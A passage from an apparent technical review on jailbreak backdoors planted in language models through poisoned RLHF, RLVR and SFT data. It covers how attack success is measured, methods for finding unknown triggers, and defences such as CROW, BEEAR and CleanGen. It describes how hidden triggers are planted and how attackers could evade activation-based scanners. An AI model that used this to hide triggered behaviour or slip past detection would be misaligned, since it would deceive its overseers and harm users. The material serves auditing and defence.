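If the poisoned model still complied with 2% of plain requests, $B$ is 41 points. If poisoning had raised that figure to 20%, $B$ would be 23 points, and the other 18 would come from general damage to the model's safety training. Guo and colleagues tested the poisoned model without the trigger, but on different datasets and with a different measure.

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, reported all four conditions. Averaged over five attacks that used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), $B$ comes to 74 points for Llama-2-13B and 33 for Mistral-7B, although their triggered jailbreak rates were almost the same, at 90% and 89%. The original Mistral model already complied with 83–84% of the requests, with or without the trigger. Poisoned training barely changed its triggered rate and lowered its untriggered rate to 58%,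 probably because the training data included refusals of plain requests.

An auditor who has downloaded a suspect model may have no clean model trained in the same way to compare it with. The usual substitute is the original developer's release, which Guo and colleagues used in their table. But a comparison with that release can't separate the effects of the poison from those of the ordinary training that came with it.

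### Two judges, one set of answers

Ji and colleagues compared their attack with a model that Rando and Tramèr released, which was trained by RLHF on data with 10% of the labels poisoned. They judged its answers with Llama Guard 3 and with their second classifier, which looks for answers that follow the harmful instruction. They also counted how many answers contained any text.

| Test set | Trigger | Llama Guard 3 | Second classifier | Non-empty answers |
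|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do-Not-Answer | Present | 45.4% | 91.4% | 100% |
| Do-Not-Answer | Absent | 35.5% | 51.6% | 9.1% |
| AdvBench | Present | 90.6% | 94.8% | 100% |
| AdvBench | Absent | 84.1% | 37.8% | 98.2% |

The judges' labels differ on the triggered answers for Do-Not-Answer, and mostly on the answers given without the trigger for AdvBench. The trigger made almost no difference to the ASR on AdvBench when Llama Guard was the judge, but raised it by 57 points when the second classifier was.

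The last column casts doubt on both. Without the trigger, fewer than a tenth of the Do-Not-Answer responses contained any text, yet the classifiers counted 35.5% and 51.6% as successes. If these figures cover the same answers, as the paper's definitions imply, both classifiers marked many blank answers as harmful. Llama Guard's input includes the request as well as the answer, and the request may have affected its output. With the trigger, the model always produced text, but often only a one-word exclamation, which isn't a refusal but is useless to an attacker.

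An auditor should therefore count empty and very short answers before calculating any ASR. Blank output can also come from a chat format that the model never saw in training, so the auditor should rule that out before attributing blank answers to the attack.

Judges can disagree even more about ordinary jailbreaks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on three models with 50 requests. One attack translated the requests into languages that are rare in training data. It succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a search for refusal phrases, but 2.7% according to a Qwen3 model that also judged how useful the answer was. In one model, 31 of the 50 answers selected for review had only translated the request back into English. No judge was the strictest for every attack. For a jailbreak that wraps the request in layers of fiction, a trained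 classifier found no successes, while the Qwen3 judge found a 37% success rate.

A judge that also supplied the training reward is likely to overstate the attack's success, because training has shaped the model's answers to score well with that judge. Ji and colleagues used Llama Guard in both roles. When they switched to the second classifier, their Llama-2 model's triggered ASR on one test set fell from 99.7% to 88.7%, and its untriggered rate on Do-Not-Answer rose from 0.2% to 7.7%. The backdoor is still strong by this measure, though less well hidden. Some of the change may reflect the second classifier's different definition of success. Nguyen and colleagues recommend separating the two roles where possible, and acknowledge that they had also used their Qwen3 judge to guide one attack and write prompts for another.

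### Scoring usefulness

The most widely used remedy for empty successes is StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. It has 313 harmful requests in six categories, each answerable with facts that a person could look up, and a scoring method. A language model decides whether the answer is a refusal ($r = 1$) or not ($r = 0$), then rates from 1 to 5 how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) it is:

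$$\text{score} = (1-r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}.$$

An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.625. A one-word reply rated 1 for each gets 0, the same as a refusal.

To check the method, five paid labellers rated 1,361 answers on the same scale from 0 to 1. StrongREJECT's scores differed from the labellers' median by 0.077 on average, while scores from a search for refusal phrases differed by 0.580. The phrase search also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order. HarmBench's classifier had an average error of 0.090, close to StrongREJECT's.

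Souly, Lu and colleagues explain why counting non-refusals exaggerates success so badly. The jailbreaks that best overcome refusals tend to make the model less capable, often because they disguise the request. The researchers confirmed this by applying the same jailbreaks to a model with no safety training, and its answers got worse.

A backdoor with a short trigger may avoid this problem, since the request stays readable. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Ji and colleagues' backdoored Qwen2.5-7B scored 73.6% with or without the trigger, and the original model scored 74.1%. Their backdoored Llama-2 model lost less than a point when they added the trigger. Researchers usually leave the trigger out of tests of general ability, so the results don't show whether the model remains competent when an attacker uses it.

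StrongREJECT scores from different papers are not always comparable. The scoring instructions that Guo and colleagues printed have the judge rate how unsafe the answer is, whereas the original instructions have it rate how convincing the answer is. Nguyen and colleagues used a different model as the judge, and note that the original accuracy checks don't carry over to it. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gave the judge only the final answer, which would miss harmful text in the reasoning before it. This matters if users can read the reasoning.

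### Pairing the two answers

To measure how often a model switches behaviour on the same request, Ji and colleagues reported a combined success rate, which counts a request only if the answer is harmful with the trigger and safe without it. The separate ASRs only give bounds on this rate. If $a$ is the ASR with the trigger and $b$ the ASR without it, the combined rate must lie between $a - b$ (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of $a$ and $1 - b$. For example, if $a$ is 70% and $b$ is 30%, the combined rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%.

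The paired rate adds little to the separate rates when $b$ is close to zero, and is most informative for models that refuse unreliably. Based on Llama Guard's figures, the paired rate for the released RLHF model on AdvBench must be between 6.5% and 15.9%, so the triggered ASR of 90.6% greatly overstates how well that backdoor was hidden.

Random sampling can produce false pairs. A model that complies half the time regardless of the trigger will appear to switch from refusal to compliance on a quarter of requests. It will also appear to switch from compliance to refusal on a quarter of them, so the auditor should report both rates. The first rate minus the second equals $a - b$.

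### Attempts, settings and repeat runs

Allowing more attempts raises the ASR even if the model is no more likely to comply on each attempt. A 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% after 90 independent attempts. Nguyen and colleagues showed this effect in a Llama-2-7B model with no backdoor. The model never complied when they made each of 50 harmful requests once. When they repeated each request 100 times, unchanged and at an ordinary sampling temperature, the Qwen3 judge identified at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. The refusal-phrase search gave 100%, partly because it counted incoherent text as compliance, and an informal reading by hand gave about 42%.

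The number of attempts must therefore be the same in all four conditions. Guo and colleagues' ASR counts an attack as successful if any of eight answers is harmful, but they averaged over the eight when they measured safety without the trigger, so one figure can't be subtracted from the other. Ji and colleagues took only the model's most likely answer, so their low rates without the trigger may understate how often users would see harmful answers at ordinary settings.

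Retraining the backdoor can also change the result. When Ji and colleagues repeated their attack on Qwen2.5-7B with four reward scales, the triggered ASR always stayed above 99%. The untriggered rate on StrongREJECT's requests was 0.6% in the published version and 6.7%, 9.3% and 13.5% in the others. A backdoor's stealth may thus vary much more between runs than its effectiveness, and a single run can make it look unusually stealthy. Lai and colleagues did better by repeating their Claude Haiku 4.5 experiment with three random seeds.

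### Unfamiliar requests and near-miss triggers

A test set that resembles the attacker's training data will make a backdoor look more general than it is. For its jailbreak experiments, BackdoorLLM took both the 400 training requests and the 120 test requests from AdvBench. AdvBench is repetitive, and Souly, Lu and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among its 520. A high ASR on such a split could come partly from the model memorizing its training requests.

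Tests are more informative when they hold out whole categories of harm or change the kind of task. Ji and colleagues trained on non-violent crime alone, and Guo and colleagues changed the task to agents and programming. For agents, the judge has to examine the commands and tool calls as well as the text.

The auditor should also test the trigger misspelt, cut in half, moved elsewhere in the prompt, and replaced by an unrelated string of the same length. If the unrelated string works equally well, the model is responding to something broader than the supposed trigger. The auditor should vary the prompts without the trigger too. Lai and colleagues tried nine trigger phrases for their hidden tool call. With the most selective type of phrase, the model made the call on 94–95% of prompts that contained the phrase and 0–18% of those that didn't. With another type, it made the call on 28–29% of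 prompts without the phrase, nearly as often as with a backdoor designed to need no trigger (32%).

### What a test with no failures proves

Suppose a suspect model gives no harmful answers to 224 prompts, the number in Rando and Tramèr's test. The true rate $p$ could still be above zero. The highest rate that would produce such a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^{224} = 0.05,$$

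which gives $p \approx 1.3\%$. So with 95% confidence, the auditor can say only that the rate is no higher than 1.3%. At that rate, a service that received a million similar requests would give about 13,000 harmful answers. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

The calculation assumes that the prompts are a random sample of the requests that matter. Near-duplicate prompts add less evidence than distinct ones, and eight answers to one prompt can't be counted as answers to eight prompts. The limit also applies only to the conditions tested, so if the 224 prompts lacked the trigger, it doesn't cover the model's behaviour when the trigger is present.

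Sampling error also affects comparisons between attacks. Assuming independent conditions with 100 requests each, the 41-point effect in Guo and colleagues' experiment has a 95% margin of error of about 12 points, so it is clearly real. The ten-point lead over PAIR has a margin of about 14 points and could be due to chance.

### Benchmarks and what they leave out

BackdoorLLM tests eight attacks on six kinds of model in more than 200 experiments, but none of the attacks uses reinforcement learning. They poison SFT data, edit weights directly, alter the model's activations as it runs, or plant misleading reasoning in the examples in a prompt.

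The paper's jailbreak rates for the original Llama-2 models are all multiples of 1/19, so they may come from as few as 19 prompts. In the table of defences, the jailbreak rates before any defence are identical to the rates listed elsewhere for a different task, misclassifying the sentiment of a text. They average 96%, while the main table gives 84% for jailbreaking on the same model. Measuring a defence's effect from the higher figure will probably overstate it by about 12 points.

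Newer work has not filled the gap. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) follows BackdoorLLM's training set-up and tests biased recommendations, invented facts and manipulated peer reviews, again planted with example answers. Fu and colleagues' PoisonBench does poison preference data, but trains only with DPO and related methods. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, names RLHF as one way a backdoor can enter a language model, but does not list it among BackdoorLLM's attack types. These benchmarks therefore don't test detectors or defences against backdoors planted by PPO or GRPO. Developers who need that evidence have to train such models themselves or ask researchers for theirs. Ji and colleagues share their backdoored models only for approved research.

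## Searching a finished model for an unknown trigger

An auditor who receives a finished model usually doesn't know the trigger, and ordinary tests don't reveal a well-hidden backdoor. Several methods can find a trigger or narrow the search, but researchers have tested most of them on backdoors planted by supervised fine-tuning, and there is much less evidence on how well they work for jailbreak backdoors planted by reinforcement learning. The leading scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of 13 clean ones, but all 41 had the same trigger and gave the same fixed response to it.

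Trying every possible trigger is infeasible. Llama-2's vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens gives roughly $3.4 \times 10^{22}$ five-token strings, and testing them all at a million per second would take about a billion years. Every practical method therefore relies on some trace that the poisoned training left in the model.

### The 2024 competition

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find the triggers in five Llama-2 models, each with 7 billion parameters. The organisers had planted a different jailbreak backdoor in each model through RLHF, using Rando and Tramèr's method. Teams submitted one string of 5 to 15 tokens for each model. A clean reward model then scored the answers to about 2,300 private test prompts with the string attached, and lower scores meant more harmful answers.

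The average scores, summed over the five models, were 12.0 without a trigger and −37.7 with the real triggers. The best of the 12 valid entries scored −33.4, and the next two scored −29.7 and −20.4. Half the teams scored closer to the result without a trigger than to the result with the real triggers.

The top two teams relied on all five models having the same base model. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. The teams guessed that poisoned training would change the embeddings of the trigger's tokens more than most. The winners compared each model with the other four and kept only the tokens that ranked among the 1,000 most changed every time. This left between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. Thirty-three candidates form only about 39 million five-token strings, few enough for a random search guided by the reward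 model. The runner-up recovered one trigger exactly and another except for its final exclamation mark, helped by the organisers' hint that some triggers were readable English.

The third team used sample answers from an older poisoned model, rather than embedding comparisons, to search for strings that made harmful answers more likely. The method worked fairly well on four models but barely changed the fifth model's score.

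An auditor would rarely have four sibling models to compare. The organisers had also poisoned 25% of the data, five times the share that Rando and Tramèr had found sufficient, which probably made the traces stronger. The contest could not measure false alarms, because every model had a backdoor and the teams knew it. The computing needed was modest, since the organisers' grants covered about 100 hours on one A100 graphics processor.

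One winning string made the fourth model's answers more harmful than the real trigger did, even though the two shared no tokens. The string may have been an ordinary jailbreak prompt, and testing it on a clean model could have shown whether it was.

### Scanning with only the weights

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner for auditors who have only the model's files. It runs the model but does not train it, and works in four steps:

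1. **Leak training data.** The scanner gives the model only the markers that come before a user's message in its chat format, then lets it continue. Backdoored models often respond by reproducing poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings.
2. **Find repeated fragments.** It groups similar outputs and takes the fragments that recur in the largest group.
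3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts these fragments into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, places each one before a few prompts, and measures how the model reacts.
4. **Test the ten best.** It flags the model if any of them changes the model's behaviour by more than a set amount.

The third step gives each candidate $x$ a score averaged over a set of prompts $P$:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big].$$

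A low score marks a likely trigger. The first term measures how strongly the candidate influences the model's processing of the rest of the prompt. This influence is weak for a real trigger because a backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately. The second term is mainly the entropy of the output, which drops when a trigger forces a particular answer. The third is based on the probability that the model still gives its normal answer, which also drops if the trigger replaces that answer. The three terms are weighted by $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$.

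The search doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because parts of it often activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

The 41 models with a fixed output had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and the scanner missed five of them. In three, it picked out part of the attacker's sentence instead of the trigger, and in the other two, the trigger was not among the fragments it had kept. The scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, though it came close to flagging one. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence, which would be a serious problem for a public hub with thousands of models.

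The 88% detection rate may also be optimistic. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 39 of the 41 models themselves and poisoned half of the training examples. Guo and colleagues needed to poison only about 2% to plant a jailbreak backdoor through RLVR. A model that has seen fewer poisoned examples may leak fewer of them.

The scanner also did well on a backdoor with varied outputs. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained six models to write insecure code when the prompt gave a particular year. The scanner found a working trigger in five of them. In four, it recovered most or all of the real trigger, and in the fifth it found an unrelated string that also made the model write insecure code.

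But this test required some knowledge of the backdoor's effect. For backdoors that produce a fixed output, the last step checks whether a candidate trigger makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions alike. For backdoors that produce insecure code, the researchers instead used a program that detects security flaws, and flagged a model if a candidate trigger more than doubled its rate of insecure code. They reported results on clean models only for the fixed-output version, so the false-alarm rate for the code version is unknown.

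An auditor searching for a jailbreak backdoor knows what effect to look for, and could count harmful answers in the last step. The third step would probably need harmful requests too, since a jailbreak trigger may not change the answers to harmless ones. These studies tested neither change. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed responses and may miss other kinds of backdoor. The paper recommends using it alongside other defences.

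### Working backwards from the attacker's target

BAIT, published in 2025, searches for the attacker's target output instead of the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that if a model has been trained to produce a fixed sentence after a trigger, it tends to complete that sentence when given the first token, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible first token, across a range of harmless prompts. After most tokens, the continuation varies with the prompt. If a token leads to the same continuation across prompts, BAIT treats the repeated text as a possible target.

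The method scores each model on this consistency, and the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes flagging any model that scores above 0.9. BAIT needs the model's token probabilities but not its weights, and its tests included three closed OpenAI models. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 over 153 models and six types of attack, compared with about 0.61 for earlier methods. A ROC-AUC of 0.98 means that a randomly chosen backdoored model would score higher than a randomly chosen clean one 98% of the time.

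Bullwinkel and colleagues got weaker results when they ran BAIT on their own fixed-output models. They report that BAIT detected 43% of backdoors for a small Qwen model, 77% for Llama-3.1-8B and 92% for Phi-4-mini, compared with 67%, 83% and 100% for their own scanner. BAIT often ranked some other string above the real target, so it needed a language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. Its running time also grows with vocabulary size, and on the Gemma models it failed to finish within 24 hours.

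*MetaBackdoor* (2026) found another gap by using prompt length as the trigger. BAIT raised no false alarms on the clean models but missed the backdoored ones. In some runs it reported a string unrelated to the attack.

### Training a model to name its own trigger

In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a backdoored model to state its own trigger. They gave the model a harmful request without the trigger, explained what a backdoor is, and asked it to guess a string that would make it comply. They rewarded each guess according to how well the string worked.

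To measure this, the researchers attach the guess to ten harmful requests and have a frozen copy of the backdoored model answer them. A language model judges the answers, and the share that are harmful is the effectiveness score, $R_{\text{ASR}}$. A second score, $R_{\text{length}}$, is 1 for a single token, falls slowly to about 0.5 at 20 tokens, and then drops quickly towards zero. The total reward is

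$$R = \frac{R_{\text{ASR}} + R_{\text{ASR}}\,R_{\text{length}}}{2}.$$

A three-token guess that works on nine of the ten requests has a length score of 0.95 and gets a reward of about 0.88. A guess that never works gets no reward, however short it is.

Almost every guess fails at first, so GRPO has little to reinforce. Shen and colleagues tested this on one jailbreak trigger. The correct trigger came up only 13 times, out of about 8,000 guesses if the run used their standard settings, and the average reward stalled at about 0.3.

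To let a rare success influence many updates, the researchers stored promising guesses and reused them. They stored a guess if its reward was above 0.5 and at least 1.5 standard deviations above its group's average. In later steps, stored guesses replaced 10% of the new ones. With this change, the model learned the correct trigger.

The method also worked on a jailbreak backdoor that Shen and colleagues had planted in Llama-3.1-8B with a one-word trigger. The average reward rose from near zero to about 0.8 within about 20 training steps, and the model later produced the exact word. Training also reached high rewards on three other models with the same trigger. Across five kinds of backdoor, the best of five guesses overlapped with the real trigger by 54% to 100% on average. The overlap was lowest for a trigger of ten repeated characters, five of which turned out to be enough to activate the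 backdoor.

The method needs the model's original training data, which include the poisoned examples, so an auditor who has only the weights can't repeat it. Before GRPO, the researchers fine-tune the model on these data with the questions and answers swapped, so that it learns which prompts lead to which answers. When they skipped this stage, GRPO failed. Shen and colleagues had in mind a company whose users supply poisoned data. Such a company would still have the data and could also search them directly for the trigger, though it might not recognise the trigger.

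They planted all five backdoors by SFT, and their evaluation gives no false-alarm rate for clean models. That rate matters because GRPO rewards any string that produces harmful answers, so on a clean model it might return an ordinary jailbreak prompt as a trigger. In the insecure-code experiment, the model similarly proposed many natural phrases that were not the trigger but still led to insecure code.

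Training ran on eight A100 processors, and the researchers say it requires much more computation than traditional defences. Once developers know the trigger, they can use it to remove the backdoor or block prompts that contain the trigger.

### Matching a clean model to the suspect

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for the region of inputs where a model behaves strangely, without trying to recover the trigger. They take a public model presumed to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They train on around 10,000 ordinary prompts, which are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy should learn the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor.

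They then run both models on new prompts. One of their two scores for a prompt $x$ adds up the difference in direction between the activations of the copy, $h^{r}$, and of the suspect, $h^{s}$, at each layer $l$:

$$s(x) = \sum_l \big(1 - \cos(h^{r}_l(x),\, h^{s}_l(x))\big).$$

A high score marks a prompt that the suspect model processes in a way the copy has not learned. Prompts related to the trigger often score highly too. One backdoor activated when users expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter did not activate it, but as a group they scored about six standard deviations above the average. An auditor who noticed such scores could test related prompts to look for the trigger.

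The researchers tested 12 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, eight of them with backdoors, on 518 groups of ten prompts. In all eight, prompts containing the real trigger stood out clearly from ordinary ones. Two of the eight came from the 2024 competition and therefore had jailbreak backdoors planted through RLHF. (The paper describes them as trained with DPO, but the competition report says RLHF.) The triggers in these two models were arbitrary strings with no related topics, so the method could not point towards them. The highest-scoring groups were instead harmful requests, such as requests for help with explosives or cyberattacks.

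That result is hard to interpret because the clean model came from the same base but had its own safety training, and two honest developers may also train their models to refuse differently. Haselhorst and colleagues think the difference was too concentrated on harmful requests to be normal, but they have no formal way to tell a backdoor from an ordinary difference in safety training. They also report no false-alarm rate for whole models. A better test would match the same clean model to several others with independent safety training and no backdoor.

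An attacker who knows about the method can try to evade it by training the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of the public model. In the Harry Potter test, the strongest version of this training lowered the Harry Potter group from first place to 86th out of 518, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. A milder version lowered the group to 31st and left the backdoor working 48% of the time. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that evasion sacrifices the backdoor. For a jailbreak, though, an attacker might accept a 48% success rate, since a user can try again.

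Each audit takes about as much compute as a short fine-tuning run. It produces a ranking for a person to investigate, and the researchers have not yet tested an automatic search that starts from that ranking.

### Probes and activation differences

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's activations and raises an alarm if the sum is high enough. In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that such probes could detect when a sleeper-agent model was about to misbehave. They built the probes from generic pairs of contrasting examples, without examples of the trigger. But as Bullwinkel and colleagues point out, a probe can raise an alarm only when a prompt activates the backdoor. Probes are therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use than to finding an unknown trigger.

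Other researchers try to isolate the backdoor inside the model. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave a particular year. Kumar then subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

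The best feature was active on 25% of the prompts with the trigger and on none of the others. This was the highest rate the test allowed, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of prompts, which is 125 out of 2,500, and 500 prompts contained the trigger. An alternative method, which analysed both models' activations together instead of subtracting one from the other, found almost nothing.

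Kumar used the known trigger to choose the best of several thousand features. An auditor without the trigger would have to inspect the features one by one. *LLM Forensics* (2026) has the same limitation. It studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a known trigger, and it found features that identified those prompts almost perfectly. These studies help explain how a backdoor works once its trigger is known, but they don't yet provide a way to find the trigger.

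### Do these methods work on jailbreaks planted by reinforcement learning?

Only three of the methods have been tried on a jailbreak backdoor planted by reinforcement learning, and the results are mixed.

| Method | Result on jailbreaks planted by reinforcement learning | False alarms on clean models | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition winners | Exact or nearly exact triggers for some models, working strings for all five | Not measured | Up to about 100 GPU-hours in grants |
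| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Not tested | 0 of 13 | 510 outputs, then scoring |
| BAIT | Missed the one GRPO model tested | None in *MetaBackdoor* | A search of the whole vocabulary |
| Shen and colleagues | Not tested | Not reported | GRPO on eight A100s |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | Pointed to harmful requests in two competition models, but not to the triggers | Not reported | A short fine-tuning run |
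| Kumar | Not tested | Not reported for whole models | An autoencoder and a clean original |

Ji and colleagues ran BAIT on one of the jailbreak backdoors they had planted with GRPO. BAIT did not detect it, which they attribute to the variety of the model's answers. This explanation fits BAIT's design, because BAIT works by recovering a fixed sentence and a jailbroken model writes a different answer to each request.

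Varied answers are less of a problem for methods that measure the trigger's effect. The competition teams used a reward model and Shen and colleagues used a judge, both of which can detect harm in any wording. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could also make backdoored models give harmful answers. A search may therefore succeed without finding the exact trigger, although Fu and colleagues found that paraphrases of a trigger were much weaker than the original.

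Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner has a different weakness, because it depends on the model having memorised its poisoned data. PPO and GRPO adjust the probabilities of the model's answers, but the trigger is in the prompt, so they are less likely to teach the model to reproduce it. Even a model trained with SFT may not leak its poisoned data. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried the leaking step on their Harry Potter model, only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor.

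The competition models would be a useful next test for the scanner, since they are public and their triggers are known. Success would not show that the scanner can find triggers planted by reinforcement learning alone, however, because Rando and Tramèr's method also includes SFT on poisoned conversations, and the models may have memorised the trigger before PPO began. Ji and colleagues' models would be a harder test, because their backdoors come from GRPO alone.

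## Removing or suppressing a backdoor

A developer who suspects a backdoor can retrain the model to remove it, or leave the weights unchanged and try to block the harmful behaviour while the model answers. Two retraining methods have removed jailbreak backdoors planted through RLHF without needing the trigger. Four other defences did much worse against the backdoor that Guo and colleagues planted through RLVR, leaving its attack success rate (ASR) above 56%. Nobody appears to have tried the two successful methods on that backdoor, so it is unclear whether it is unusually hard to remove or the four defences were poorly suited to it.

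### Defences that change the weights

CROW, BEEAR and latent adversarial training are all based on the assumption that a trigger disturbs a model's internal states. The developer creates other disturbances and trains the model to behave properly despite them, so the developer doesn't need to know the trigger.

Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, compared the internal states of neighbouring layers. In a clean model these states are similar, but a trigger makes them change abruptly. For a text of $T$ tokens and a model with $N$ layers, the consistency loss is

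$$L_{\text{cons}} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{l=2}^{N}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1-\cos\big(H_t^{(l)},\,H_t^{(l-1)}\big)\Big),$$

where $H_t^{(l)}$ is the state for token $t$ at layer $l$. The loss is close to zero when successive states point in nearly the same direction. CROW shifts the input embeddings slightly in the direction that raises this loss, and then trains the model to minimise

$$L_{\text{LM}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}}.$$

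The first term keeps the model good at predicting ordinary text, and the second is the consistency loss under the disturbance. Training pushes the growth of disturbances at each layer towards zero, which is meant to stop small ones from building up as they pass through the model. If each of 32 layers enlarged a disturbance by 10%, it would end up about 21 times as large.

CROW needs only 100 clean examples and under four minutes on one A100 processor. On Llama-2-13B, it cut the average ASR of five backdoors from 90% to 7%, while ordinary fine-tuning on 100 clean examples left it at 63%. One of the five still worked 25% of the time after CROW. All five were planted through SFT and made the model refuse ordinary requests, the reverse of a jailbreak.

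The method also needs tuning. For one backdoor in Llama-2-7B, the usual setting reduced the ASR from 94.5% to 19.6%, and raising $\alpha$ by 1 brought it below 3%. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the ASR, so they can't tell which setting has worked.

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, found that a trigger shifts a model's internal states in roughly the same direction whatever the request. BEEAR therefore searches for a single disturbance, $\delta$, that makes the model start to comply with many harmful requests at once:

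$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(y_h \mid x_i, \delta\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(y_s \mid x_i, \delta\big)\Big].$$

Here $N$ is the number of requests, and $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model is likely to give the stated answer to request $x_i$. The harmful answer $y_h$ is just the word "Sure", and the safe answer $y_s$ is the model's own refusal without a trigger. BEEAR then trains the model to refuse even with $\delta^{*}$ added, mixing in ordinary conversations to preserve the model's other abilities. It repeats both steps until a helpfulness score stabilises.

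Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on two of the RLHF-poisoned models from the 2024 competition. With the trigger present, the ASR fell from 95.0% and 91.7% to 0.8%, or one request in 120. In five Llama-2 models with jailbreak backdoors planted by SFT, it fell from 76–83% to 0–7.5%. Helpfulness scores rose slightly in most cases. These results may somewhat overstate BEEAR's effectiveness, because the 400 requests used for repair and the 120 used for testing all came from AdvBench, which contains many near-duplicates.

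In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used a separate disturbance for each prompt instead of searching for a shared one. An automated adversary alters the model's activations at several layers, within a size limit, to bring out a chosen harmful answer, and the model learns to give the safe answer anyway. Combined with DPO, this method removed RLHF-planted backdoors from all five models tested. Each training run took less than 12 hours on one processor.

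BEEAR and latent adversarial training both need the developer to describe the unwanted behaviour, at least roughly. This is easy for a jailbreak backdoor, since the unwanted behaviour is compliance with harmful requests. Zeng and colleagues warn that BEEAR may fail if the attacker wanted something quite different, such as a particular web address in the answer. They did not test BEEAR against an attacker who designs a backdoor to survive it, and Min and colleagues did not test CROW in this way either.

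### Defences that act while the model answers

CleanGen runs a second model, the reference, alongside the suspect one. As Guo and colleagues describe it, CleanGen compares the probabilities the two models give to each new token:

$$s = \frac{P_{\text{suspect}}(\text{token})}{P_{\text{reference}}(\text{token})}.$$

If the ratio $s$ exceeds a threshold, CleanGen goes back to that token, replaces it with the reference model's prediction, and continues from there. With a threshold of 20, suppose a trigger makes the suspect model 90% likely to open with a compliant word that the reference gives a 1% chance. Then $s$ is 90 and CleanGen replaces the word. If the reference gives the word a 10% chance, $s$ is 9 and the word stays. The reference must not share the backdoor, and running it adds computation to every answer.

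Reminders require fewer resources. Self-Reminder adds a sentence after the user's prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests. RPO adds 20 tokens after the system prompt, chosen by repeatedly testing them against the strongest jailbreak its designers could find. Both rely on the model's tendency to refuse, which a jailbreak backdoor switches off.

A separate classifier can check the user's request, the model's answer or both. A trigger planted in the model should have no effect on a classifier with a different origin. A short trigger also doesn't hide the harmful request from a classifier that checks inputs.

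There is some indirect evidence that output classifiers can work. Llama Guard 3, which Ji and colleagues used to measure their backdoor, would have blocked nearly all of the triggered answers if a service had used it as an output filter. But it had also supplied the training reward, so this is close to the best case for the filter. An attacker who controls the reward could instead train the model to evade a filter they expect.

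Llama Guard did less well on the model that Rando and Tramèr released. On one test set it flagged fewer than half of the triggered answers, although many of those answers were useless. Lai and colleagues found that text classifiers are also a poor defence against backdoors that act through tool calls. The filter should also check any reasoning that users can see.

### Four defences against an RLVR backdoor

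Guo and colleagues tested CROW, CleanGen and the two kinds of reminder on backdoors in Qwen2.5-3B. They planted one backdoor through RLVR with 200 poisoned prompts, and others through SFT with 50, 100 or 200 poisoned examples. The table gives the ASR with the trigger present.

| Defence | SFT, 50 examples | SFT, 200 examples | RLVR, 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 78.8% | 68.9% |
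| RPO | 62.0% | 77.5% | 61.5% |
| Self-Reminder | 53.5% | 68.0% | 56.5% |
| CleanGen | 19.5% | 28.5% | 57.0% |
| CROW | 16.0% | 23.5% | 61.0% |

CROW and CleanGen removed most of the SFT backdoors' effect but little of the RLVR backdoor's. The backdoor planted with 50 SFT examples started at almost the same attack success rate as the RLVR one, so initial strength does not explain the difference. CROW reduced the 50-example backdoor's success rate to close to 13%, the original model's rate under the same defence.

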